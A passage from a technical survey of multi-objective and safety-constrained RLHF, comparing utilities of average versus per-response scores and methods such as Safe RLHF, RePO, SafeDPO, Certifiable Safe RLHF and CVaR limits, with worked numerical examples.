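Changing the utility function can't fix this, because if u never falls when an average score rises, its slopes are never negative, and no non-negative weights raise C above the one-third share it had under the reference policy. The previous section showed that a nonlinear utility applied to each response can rank a balanced answer first when no weighted sum would, but a utility of the averages can't do that.

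The best policy must satisfy the formula, but other policies may satisfy it too. If u is concave, there is only one solution. The product is not concave, but in this example the penalty is strong enough to leave a single solution. With the utility x² + y² of player 1 in the (Im)balancing act, a model that can give only A or B has three solutions when β = 1. The even mix is worth 8, while almost always giving A, or almost always giving B, is worth about 15.3 after the penalty, so a training run that settled on the even mix would have found the worst solution.

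The formula also requires u to be differentiable. The minimum is not differentiable where two averages are equal, and a developer who maximises the minimum often ends up at such a point. The best policy there still follows a weighted sum, but the weights must be the ones that keep the averages equal. Functions with jumps are a bigger problem. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, points out that some utility functions have no optimal policy even when states and actions are finite. Suppose a developer without a KL penalty wants the highest average helpfulness for which average harmlessness is strictly above 1. A model that chooses between A and B can give A 74% of the time, or 74.9%, but at 75% it breaks the condition, so there is always a slightly better policy.

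### What the weights depend on

In an ordinary weighted sum, the developer picks the weights directly, but here they depend on the reference policy, the penalty, the prompts and the developer's choice of u.

Suppose the reference policy in the example gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Average harmlessness then starts out low, so the product rises faster when harmlessness improves. At the new optimum, the weights are about 1.76 on helpfulness and 2.22 on harmlessness, and the model gives A 55% of the time, B 43% and C 2%. With a stronger penalty, β = 10, the model stays closer to the reference policy, average harmlessness stays low, and the weights are 0.94 and 2.95. The implied trade-off goes from roughly 4:5 to 1:3 even though nobody's preferences have changed.

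More strangely, the answer a user gets to one prompt depends on what other users are asking. Suppose the reference policy is again uniform, β = 1, and users send a second prompt as often as the first. The only possible answer to the second prompt scores (4, 0). This raises average helpfulness, which makes harmlessness more valuable on every prompt. On the original prompt, the refusal's share rises from 47% to 85%.

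That may be reasonable for a company watching its overall record, but few users would accept it as a reason for refusing them. The prompt-level objective, E_x[u(E_y[r])], avoids this problem because it bases each prompt's weights only on that prompt's average scores. It still favours A and B over C.

### Power means and target sets

The most developed method of this kind for language models comes from Xiong and Singh. Their utility function is the weighted power mean,

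(α₁r₁^p + … + α_m r_m^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where the weights α add up to one. They note that a few axioms from social choice theory, such as symmetry and scale invariance, lead to this family of functions. The exponent p sets how much a low score drags down the total. With equal weights, the scores (4, 1) are worth 2.5 when p = 1, which is the ordinary average. They are worth 2 as p approaches 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, 1.6 when p = −1, and 1 as p goes to minus infinity, where only the lowest score counts. The scores (2, 2) are worth 2 whatever p is, so a developer who chooses between the two is in effect choosing p.

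Power means need non-negative scores, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Xiong and Singh therefore assume a known baseline policy whose average score on every criterion is a fixed constant. The choice of constant affects which policy is best, much as the choice of reference response does for the log-sigmoid utility.

The paper defines the power mean for each response but then optimises it on the policy's average scores, which is a different goal when p is below 1. Xiong and Singh say the limiting case, in which only the lowest score counts, suits someone who wants a model with "no obvious drawback for any of the objectives". An even mix of A and B has no obvious drawback in its average scores, (2, 2), but every answer it gives has one.

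The change of goal also reduces the computation their method needs. With a weighted sum whose weights add up to one, a developer can train one model per criterion and then combine the models without further training. The developer multiplies the models' probabilities for each response, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results. This gives exactly the policy that training on the weighted sum would give. Xiong and Singh observe that this shortcut fails for a nonlinear utility of each response. It works for a nonlinear utility of the averages because, as the calculation above shows, the best policy in that case is the one that training on a weighted sum would give, so the only difficulty is finding the weights.

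The aim is to bring the policy's average scores as close as possible to a target set, which contains every list of average scores whose power mean is at least some number c. At each step, the method finds the nearest point in this set and uses the gap on each criterion as that criterion's weight in an ordinary weighted-sum problem. Suppose only the lowest score counts, c = 2, and the policy averages (1.5, 1). The nearest point in the target set is (2, 2), so the gaps are 0.5 and 1, and the next problem puts a third of the weight on the first criterion and two thirds on the second. If the policy averaged (3, 1), the nearest point would be (3, 2), and all the weight would go to the second criterion.

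The target has to be well chosen. Xiong and Singh show that the method matches maximising the worst average score if c is close to the best value any policy can reach. If c is far too high, the method acts more like maximising the sum of the averages. Compare a policy that averages (4, 1) with one that averages (2, 2). When c = 2, the method prefers the second, which is in the target set, while the first is 1 away. When c = 5, the distances are about 4.12 and 4.24, so the method prefers the first. A developer who sets a high standard for the worst criterion could therefore end up neglecting it.

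Xiong and Singh subtract the KL penalty from each criterion's average before applying the power mean, whereas the objective at the start of this section subtracts it afterwards. In their version, the weights always add up to one. In the example with the geometric mean, the weights are then ½ each and the model gives C about 23% of the time. An advantage of subtracting the penalty first is that the policy depends only on how the scoring function ranks combinations of averages, so the product and its square root give the same policy. If we subtract it afterwards, using the product instead of its square root acts like weakening the penalty.

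Xiong and Singh prove that their algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning its average shortfall per round goes to zero as the rounds continue. The approach builds on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about steering average payoffs into a target set. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the theorem assumes a convex target set and exact best responses. Training a neural network gives only approximate best responses, so the convergence result does not carry over directly. Widely used RLHF systems do not use this approach.

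With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the worst average score is also the best policy for some weighted sum. Xiong and Singh's claim in their abstract that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one" is therefore true only of weights fixed before the outcome is known.

The developer still has to choose p and α. Xiong and Singh suggest estimating α from how often people mention each criterion when they give feedback. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a summary by Shapira, Xiong and Singh of their group's work, also describes building a small portfolio of policies so that, for each rule in a wide range, at least one policy is nearly optimal. Someone can then compare actual models without first choosing an exponent.

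### The independence axiom

SER with a nonlinear utility conflicts with the independence axiom, a basic assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. For example, a traveller who prefers Rome to Paris should prefer a coin toss between Rome and London to one between Paris and London, because the two tosses differ only when the result isn't London.

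The three answers violate this. A policy that always gives C is worth 2.25, and one that always gives A is worth 0. Mixing each evenly with B reverses the preference. The mixture of C and B averages (0.75, 2.75), which is worth about 2.06, and the mixture of A and B averages (2, 2), which is worth 4. Under ESR, the two mixtures are worth 1.125 and 0, so the order doesn't change.

Under SER, a continuous utility function avoids such reversals only if it ranks average scores the same way as some weighted sum. If two policies are equally good, independence requires a 50/50 mixture of them to be equally good too. Mixing with a third policy then serves the same purpose in the argument as adding constants to Bradley–Terry scores did in the previous section, and average scores that tie again lie on parallel straight lines.

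Economists have studied preferences like these since experiments showed that people often violate the independence axiom. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that the main tools of expected utility theory still work without the axiom, provided preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities. For small changes in the probabilities, a person with such preferences behaves as if maximising the average of an ordinary utility function, called the local utility function. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, notes that this function does not stay the same under large changes in risk.

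Under SER, the local utility of a response is its weighted score, with the weights determined by the current averages. It predicts the effect of small changes to the policy well, but can be wrong about large ones. In the example, both criteria have a weight of 1.97, so moving 1% of the probability from C to A should add about 0.02 to the utility, and it does. The same weights also imply that always giving A would be slightly better than the SER policy, but the utility would fall from 3.87 to 0.

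Whether breaking the axiom is a mistake depends on what counts as an outcome. If each response is an outcome, an SER developer looks inconsistent, because they choose a mixture of A and B but would prefer C to any single answer it produces. If the outcome is instead the average of n independent responses, the expected utility of the even mixture of A and B is 4 − 4/n. For one response this is 0, the ESR value. For 3 responses it is 2.67, which is better than always giving C, and for 100 it is 3.96, nearly the SER value of 4. A developer who treats the whole deployment as one outcome can therefore use SER and obey the axiom almost exactly, but for a user who asks a single question, n is 1 and the mixture's expected utility is still 0.

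### What a single reward can express

The formula for the best policy seems to contradict a theorem. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action can replace several rewards only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of the original rewards. Maximising the worst average does not meet this condition, except in degenerate cases where one reward is always the lowest. Maximising one average subject to a minimum on another does not meet it either. They compare the theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's result that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are.

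But the calculation above found a scalar reward, the implied weighted sum, for any smooth utility function. Both results hold because Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, while the calculation only produces a reward that gives the best policy the highest score. In the example, the implied reward gives 7.87 to a model that always answers A and 5.90 to one that always answers C, although the utility function ranks the second model higher.

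They chose the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward should also compare imperfect ones correctly. They also point out that finding a reward that only makes one chosen policy optimal is almost trivial, at least when that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Imperfect training is a problem for implied weights too. A developer who worked out the weights and then stopped training early could end up with a policy that scores well on the weighted sum but badly on the utility function.

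The KL penalty also matters, because it breaks ties between policies by making one particular mixture better than the rest. Without it, the best SER policy in the example is an even mix of A and B, with implied weights of 2 and 2. A and B each have a weighted score of 8, so any mixture of them maximises the reward, including always giving A, whose utility is 0. Skalse and Abate prove more generally, in a supplement, that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is itself optimal, so no ordinary reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only best policy. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) proves that for some concave utilities, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies.

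A weak penalty doesn't reliably break ties, because small errors in the weights can outweigh it. Suppose β = 0.05 and the developer trains with fixed weights of 2.02 and 1.98, each within about 1% of the right value. A is then about 25 times as likely as B, the averages are about (3.84, 0.16), and the utility is 0.6, although nearly 4 was possible. So even a good estimate of the implied weights is a poor substitute for updating them as the averages change.

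A second theorem by Skalse and Abate concerns ESR on tasks with many steps. If rewards are discounted at a rate of at least 0.5 per step, and a new reward has to rank every possible course of events as the old one does, the new totals must be a rescaled and shifted version of the old ones. A developer therefore can't make an agent averse to risk by replacing each step's reward with another. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tasks shaped like a tree, in which each situation can arise in only one way, but consider it of limited use because the designer would have to know the environment in detail. Text generation fits the exception quite well, since the text so far records everything the model has written, and the developer can score the finished response. This is why the previous section could use any function on a complete response.

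### Training with weights that move

Training a model under SER requires updating the weights during training. Skalse and Abate suggested following the gradient of the utility function directly, and *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) had already shown how to do this. The developer runs the current policy, uses the results to estimate the current reward, and makes an ordinary training update with that reward and the same data. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes the gradient of the utility as acting like a reward that depends on the policy.

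Large updates can keep the policy swinging between A and B. Suppose the model in the running example averages (2.2, 1.8), which gives weights of 1.8 and 2.2. Training fully on those weights makes B 79% likely and moves the averages to about (0.71, 3.24). The new weights, 3.24 and 0.71, make A 99.9% likely, and the next round makes B almost certain. The model never settles, like the two friends in the (Im)balancing act, although only one developer is involved. One remedy is to change the policy a little at a time. Another is to use a mixture of all the policies found along the way, which is the kind of policy the guarantee in the 2026 paper covers.

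Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, adapted the idea to language models. Their objective is

g(R₁, …, R_m) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R_i is the average score on criterion i and g combines the averages. At each step, the algorithm samples a group of responses, estimates the averages, and replaces each response's reward with its effect on g. If R_i is a plain average, that effect is the weighted score described above, with the slopes of g as the weights. The rest of GRPO stays as it was, so the change is easy to make in existing software.

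One choice of g they mention is a smooth version of the minimum,

−(1/γ) · log(w₁e^(−γR₁) + … + w_m e^(−γR_m)).

The function's slopes with respect to the averages are weights that always add up to one and favour the lowest average. With γ = 1, equal w and averages of (3, 1), the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. Both weights approach ½ as γ approaches 0, and the lower average's weight approaches 1 as γ grows.

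Takakura and colleagues focus mainly on a different source of nonlinearity, best-of-N sampling. Developers often sample several responses from a finished model and keep the one that scores highest. If some users want the most helpful of N responses and others the most harmless, the model should offer a range to choose from. They give an example in which responses are numbers between 0 and 1, and one reward is highest at 0 and the other at 1. A model trained on the plain average of the two rewards always answers 0.5. If users will pick the better of two samples, the best model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1, and the average reward after picking rises from 0.75 to 0.83. With more samples, the best model's answers concentrate near 0 and 1.

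The researchers found the same pattern in a language model. They trained Mistral 7B with one reward for responses of length close to 50 and another for length close to 150. Ordinary GRPO produced mostly medium-length responses, which suited neither reward, while the new method produced a mix of short and long ones. They then trained a version of Alpaca 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, assuming that users would pick the best of four responses. The new method offered better trade-offs between the two scores than ordinary training, but only with that selection. This is expected, because the method trained the model on the assumption that users would choose among its responses.

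In both experiments, g was a weighted sum, and the nonlinearity came from best-of-N sampling. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can optimise a nonlinear function of the policy, but they don't test a nonlinear way of combining criteria. *LEMUR* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with an experiment that applies a nonlinear welfare function to rewards learned separately from different teachers. It leaves ESR objectives to future work.

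Takakura and colleagues also prove that their method converges to the best policy exponentially fast when the objective is concave and sufficiently smooth. The speed depends on β, which was 0.0001 in the length experiment. With that β and typical values of the smoothness constant, the exponential phase would begin only after tens of thousands of steps. When the algorithm estimates the averages from samples, the bound also includes an error term multiplied by 2/β, which is 20,000 here, even though the rewards span less than 1. The theory gives a reason to expect the method to work, but the experiments are better evidence that it does.

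A developer who used a nonlinear g would also have to choose whether to average scores over one prompt or many. The objective averages each score over all prompts before applying g, but the algorithm is written for the responses to a single prompt. Estimating the averages from one prompt's eight responses would optimise the prompt-level objective, with separate weights for each prompt. Optimising the overall objective would require pooling the averages across many prompts. With a weighted sum the two objectives are the same, so the choice made no difference in the published experiments. Small groups also shift the result slightly towards ESR, because each response affects the averages that determine its own weights.

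### Caring about single responses and averages together

Developers need not choose between the two levels. Mertens and colleagues argue that many problems involve both, and give the example of three employees who handle toxic substances. The most hazardous task exposes the most skilled employee to a dose of about 17.5 a day and the least skilled to about 56, and the harm from a single day's dose rises steeply around 25. If only single-day doses mattered, the employer should always give that task to the most skilled person. But over a 30-day month that person would accumulate about 525, and the harm from a month's total rises steeply around 400. If only monthly totals or long-run averages mattered, the employer should spread the exposure around, even if that means harmful doses on some days. Mertens and colleagues say that existing methods handle each timescale separately rather than all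 at once.

For a language model with one response per prompt, the combination is fairly simple. Suppose v is the utility of a single response and u the utility of the averages, and the developer maximises E[v(r)] + u(E[r]) minus the KL penalty. The same calculation as before gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp([v(r(x, y)) + ∇u(μ*) · r(x, y)]/β).

Each response earns its own utility plus its weighted contribution to the averages. If both v and u are the product of the two scores, the model in the running example gives the balanced answer about 45% of the time, compared with 83% under ESR alone and 6.5% under SER alone.

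## Safety limits on the average response and on every response

Many developers treat safety as a limit that a model must stay within, rather than as a score to trade against helpfulness. The limit can apply to the average response or to every response. Researchers have trained the same models both ways, so comparing the results shows the practical effect of applying the limit before or after averaging.

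### Safe RLHF

Much of this work builds on a method from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. They asked raters which response in each pair was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. Raters also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, R, on the answers about helpfulness and a cost model, C, on the answers about harm.

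The safety labels give the cost model a meaningful zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores normally lack. Unsafe responses should get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The cost is roughly the log-odds that a response is unsafe, so a cost of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% chance and a cost of −10 to about 0.005%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

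maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

with the usual KL penalty. This is an SER objective. If R̄ and C̄ are the policy's average reward and average cost, the utility function is

u(R̄, C̄) = R̄ if C̄ ≤ 0, and −∞ if C̄ > 0.

The function is discontinuous at zero, the safety limit. Extra safety adds no value once the average is below the limit, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for an average above it. Since an average of exactly zero is acceptable, a best policy exists whenever some policy meets the limit.

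A hard cutoff has no useful gradient for training to follow, so the algorithm maximises the weighted sum R − λC and adjusts the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. With the settings from the first round of training, if λ were 1 and the average cost were 2 above the limit, an update would raise λ by about 2%. The algorithm also divides the sum by 1 + λ, so when λ is 3, helpfulness has a weight of ¼ and cost a weight of ¾.

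If training succeeds, λ settles at the implied weight from the previous section, which here brings the average cost exactly to the limit. (If the model would meet the limit anyway, λ falls towards zero.) The right fixed weight would therefore lead to the same best policy. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the adjustable one. But they tried nothing between 2 and 5, for example, so a better fixed weight may exist. The main advantage of the multiplier is that the developer doesn't have to search for the weight.

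Alpaca-7B, a small language model, went through three rounds of training, with added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from earlier versions. The limit on the average cost was lowered from 0 to −3 after the first round. The share of responses that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%.

### Safety compensation

A safety limit on the average response lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit, although the second response is unsafe.

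A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this, but safe answers can also offset dangerous ones within a single prompt. Suppose a model can give a dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of 2, a refusal with a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −4, or a cautious answer with a helpfulness of 1.5 and a cost of −0.5. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and β = 1. Under the average limit, λ is about 0.54, and the best policy gives the dangerous answer 56% of the time, which the limit allows because each refusal offsets the cost of two dangerous answers.

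The model gives more dangerous answers when the cost model scores the refusal as even safer. If the refusal's cost is −10 instead of −4, each refusal offsets five dangerous answers, and the share of dangerous answers rises to 75%. Yet this change only raises the cost model's estimated probability that the refusal is safe from 98.2% to 99.995%.

### A penalty on each response

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), removes the credit for extra safety. It replaces the cost with max(C, 0), which is zero for every safe response and equal to the cost for every unsafe one. The objective is

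E[R(x, y) − λ · max(C(x, y), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For a fixed λ, this is an ESR objective, because the expression in the square brackets is a utility that depends on one response at a time. In Peng and colleagues' example, the two responses have penalties of 0 and 5λ, and the first does not offset the second. Since max(C, 0) is never negative, its average can be zero only if every response the model might give is safe, so requiring the average to be zero puts a limit on every response.

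The best policies for the three answers are:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Share with average limit | Share with penalty, λ = 3 | Share if unsafe answers are banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 2 | 56% | 2% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 26% | 18% | 18% |
| Cautious | 1.5 | −0.5 | 18% | 80% | 82% |

The average limit leads to more dangerous answers and more refusals, because the model needs refusals to offset the dangerous answers and bring its average down. RePO's penalty must be large enough, however. With λ = 0.54, the value from the average limit, the model would give the dangerous answer 77% of the time under RePO's objective, because refusals no longer receive a bonus.

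RePO therefore raises λ as long as the model gives any unsafe responses, and never lowers it. Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B. The algorithm also divides the signal from unsafe responses by 1 + λ, so at the cap, helpfulness has a weight of 1/16 on those responses and cost has 15/16. In practice, RePO strongly discourages unsafe responses but doesn't forbid them.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, ban unsafe responses outright, as Dai and colleagues originally wanted to. They give every unsafe response a reward of −∞, so the limit applies to each response rather than to the average. To get the best policy, one removes the unsafe responses and applies the usual formula to the rest. This requires the reference policy to have some chance of giving a safe response to each prompt.

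Their method trains directly on pairs of responses, without a reward or cost model. If raters preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it reverses the preference, and if both are unsafe, it discards the pair. No amount of helpfulness can then make up for a response being unsafe. But the method relies on the safety labels, so it treats a safe response mislabeled as unsafe the same as a dangerous one.

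### How many unsafe responses remain

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains on preference pairs for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. They tested Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the cost model from training to evaluate responses to one set of prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to evaluate responses to another set of risky prompts.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Unsafe according to cost model | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
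|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

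Llama with Safe RLHF is a clear case of compensation. Its average cost was far below the limit of zero, but nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. SACPO's result on Llama is less informative about compensation, because that model didn't meet even the average limit.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of max(C, 0), though. RePO also reached lower average costs, and a stricter limit might have left Safe RLHF with fewer unsafe responses. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was Dai and colleagues' first-round model, which had a limit of 0, not their final one. For Llama, Peng and colleagues divided RePO's helpfulness signal by 20 and used a higher learning rate for RePO than for Safe RLHF.

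Another of their experiments tests the mechanism more directly. They chose prompts on which Alpaca already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit put little pressure on the model to improve, and the number of unsafe responses stayed high, whereas it fell with RePO. In their experiments of this kind, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

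GPT-4o classified even the RePO models' answers as unsafe for more than a quarter of the risky prompts. The two columns aren't directly comparable because they use different prompts, but a limit on every response can only be as reliable as the cost model used to identify unsafe responses.

### The case for limiting the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a penalty that applies only above a limit, but they take the average first. Their objective is

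E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0),

where d is the limit. With d = 0 and Peng and colleagues' costs of −10 and 5, averaging first gives max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so there is no penalty. Applying the maximum to each response first gives (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The two methods use the same function and the same costs, and differ only in the order of the operations.

In the example with three answers, any λ above 0.54 in Pandit and colleagues' objective gives the same policy as Safe RLHF, with 56% dangerous answers, because the penalty is zero once the average is within the limit. By contrast, every increase in λ in RePO's objective makes dangerous answers rarer.

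Pandit and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a limit on every response would make training "brittle", because training would have to focus on the worst violation among all possible responses. This is a fair objection to an absolute ban, but it doesn't apply to RePO's penalty, which averages the violations, so a very rare one has little effect. Pandit and colleagues also say that guarantees for each instance are essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but a limit on the average doesn't provide such guarantees.

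A better argument for the average is that errors in the cost model can cancel out. Suppose several responses are exactly on the border, with a true cost of 0, and the cost model is equally likely to score each one 2 too high or 2 too low. The average cost is still 0, but the average of max(C, 0) is 1. RePO would penalise these responses for noise, and a ban would exclude half of them. But errors in one direction don't cancel, and Pandit and colleagues found many of these. Safe RLHF's cost model classified it as unsafe to tell a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. It classified only 230 of 1,000 responses from Pandit and colleagues' own model as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 842 were.

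They blame this partly on the training formula, because k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons could push a safe response's cost above zero. But in Dai and colleagues' published formula, every comparison includes both responses' labels, so the number of label terms grows just as fast. Their other explanation, that the cost model reacts to alarming words, fits the lock example better.

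Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model to predict whether a response is unsafe, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. This range limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones, even though the method averages the costs before applying the limit. On this scale, costs of −10 and 5 become roughly 0.00 and 0.99. Their average is about 0.50, which would violate a limit of 0.1. If the outputs are accurate probabilities, a limit of 0.1 on the average means that at most 10% of responses are unsafe. The method is therefore closer to RePO than it appears from its formula, because it applies a nonlinear function to each response before averaging.

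"Certifiable" refers to a theorem that the average cost will exceed the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. For rewards of up to 10 and an ε of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. This minimum doubles if rewards can be negative, as Bradley–Terry scores can. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, without calculating R_max.

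In their tests, human judges compared responses to 1,172 prompts and preferred the new model to Safe RLHF on harmlessness by 677 to 455, with 40 ties. On 120 jailbreak prompts, the new cost model classified 14 of the new model's responses and 98 of Safe RLHF's as unsafe. These results support the method as a whole, but they aren't evidence that an average limit is better than a limit on every response, because both models had an average limit and the new one also had a different cost model.

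### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

Safe RLHF trains the model to keep its average cost below the limit but doesn't check whether the finished model does so on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add such a check in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train the model under a slightly stricter limit than they need, then measure its costs on prompts held out from training and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true average. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

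Suppose the limit is 0, the measured average cost is −0.5, and the costs have a standard deviation of 10. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average is about −0.5 + 1.28 × 10/√n, where n is the number of test prompts. The bound is −0.3 with 4,000 prompts, so the model passes. With 100 prompts it is about 0.8, and the model fails because 100 prompts are too few to rule out an average above zero.

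The method guarantees at most a 10% chance, or whatever rate the developer chooses, of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover individual responses. If a model's costs were −10 half the time and 5 the other half, the upper bound on its average cost would be about −2.3 with 4,000 prompts. The model would pass easily, although half of its responses are unsafe.

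The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which is unlikely if some users are looking for jailbreaks. The bound assumes that the average of the measured costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. A more serious problem is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so an average cost below zero has no clear meaning.

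In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. That is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. But every model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches a bad one. In single runs with Llama 3.2 3B at each of five limits between 0 and −12, the new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

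### Limits on the worst responses

A developer can also limit the average cost of only the worst responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can apply a measure of this kind, conditional value at risk (CVaR), to rewards in RLHF. CVaR is the average over a chosen fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst. If the fraction is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks, only the very worst responses count.

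In the example with three answers, if the worst 10% of responses must have an average cost of at most zero, the model can give the dangerous answer at most 2% of the time. Only the cautious answers within that 10% can offset its cost, so the refusals no longer help. CVaR is neither ESR nor SER, because whether a response counts depends on how bad the model's other responses are.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the trained model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of cost. Training uses a looser condition that sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and requires the improvements to add up to at least a set amount. Ranks where the trained model is worse count as zero.

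This can again let low costs on some responses make up for high costs on others. If the reference model's costs are −1 and 1 and the trained model's are −10 and 5, the improvement of 9 counts but the deterioration of 4 is ignored. The paper's method lets developers reduce this problem by giving more weight to the highest costs. The researchers report that their models were more harmless than those from Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

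### Who would want which limit

Refusing one user doesn't protect another who gets a dangerous answer, or a bystander whom that second user harms by following it. To protect both, the limit should apply to each response.

An average limit doesn't suit even a company that runs the model and is responsible for millions of responses, because safer responses don't cancel out the harm from unsafe ones. If 1% of answers lead to injuries, making the other 99% even safer doesn't prevent any of those injuries. Whether the company wants few unsafe responses or little total harm, it should score each response before averaging.

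Limiting the average of raw costs would suit a computing budget, where short answers can offset long ones. Although safe responses don't offset harmful ones in the same way, Dai and colleagues adopted the average because it was easier to train on. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from this limit, but applies the trade-off while a trained model generates text, without retraining it.

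How strict a limit on single responses should be depends on what the model is for. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues suggest that a medical service may need almost no harmful answers, while a general assistant can accept more risk to be more useful. The person hurt by a stricter limit is often someone with a harmless request, like the novelist asking about locks, whose answer the cost model wrongly rates as dangerous.

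## Multi-criteria comparisons treated as a game

All the methods so far start by turning people's judgements into scores for single responses. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) instead has people compare options on each criterion and treats the win rates as the payoff vectors of a two-player game. Win rates have a natural midpoint at 50%, where two options are evenly matched, so they avoid the problem that Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero.

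### The von Neumann winner

With a single criterion, the obvious choice is a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. But there may not be one. If one rater ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) solve this by allowing a random choice. Their von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over the options that wins at least half the time against every option. In the example, it picks each option a third of the time. Against A, its picks of A, B and C win with probability ½, ⅓ and ⅔, which average to ½.

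A von Neumann winner, a mixed strategy that wins at least half the time against any option, always exists. In the corresponding game, two players each name an option, and the first player's payoff is the chance that their option wins. Both players have the same choices, so neither has an advantage, and the minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists.

This rule can disagree with Bradley–Terry training. In the earlier example with ten raters, A is the von Neumann winner because it beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but the reward model, which follows the Borda count, ranks B first. Dudík and colleagues also point out that adding identical copies of an option can change the Borda winner even though nobody's preferences have changed. With four copies of A on the list, A wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so A, which is still the von Neumann winner, becomes the Borda winner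 too.

### A mixture that beats both its parts

Bhatia and colleagues use two policies for a self-driving car, one tuned for comfort and the other for speed, to illustrate their objection to a single overall comparison. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one. But a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either one, perhaps because the comfortable policy is too slow, the fast one is too rough, and the mixture is acceptable in both speed and comfort.

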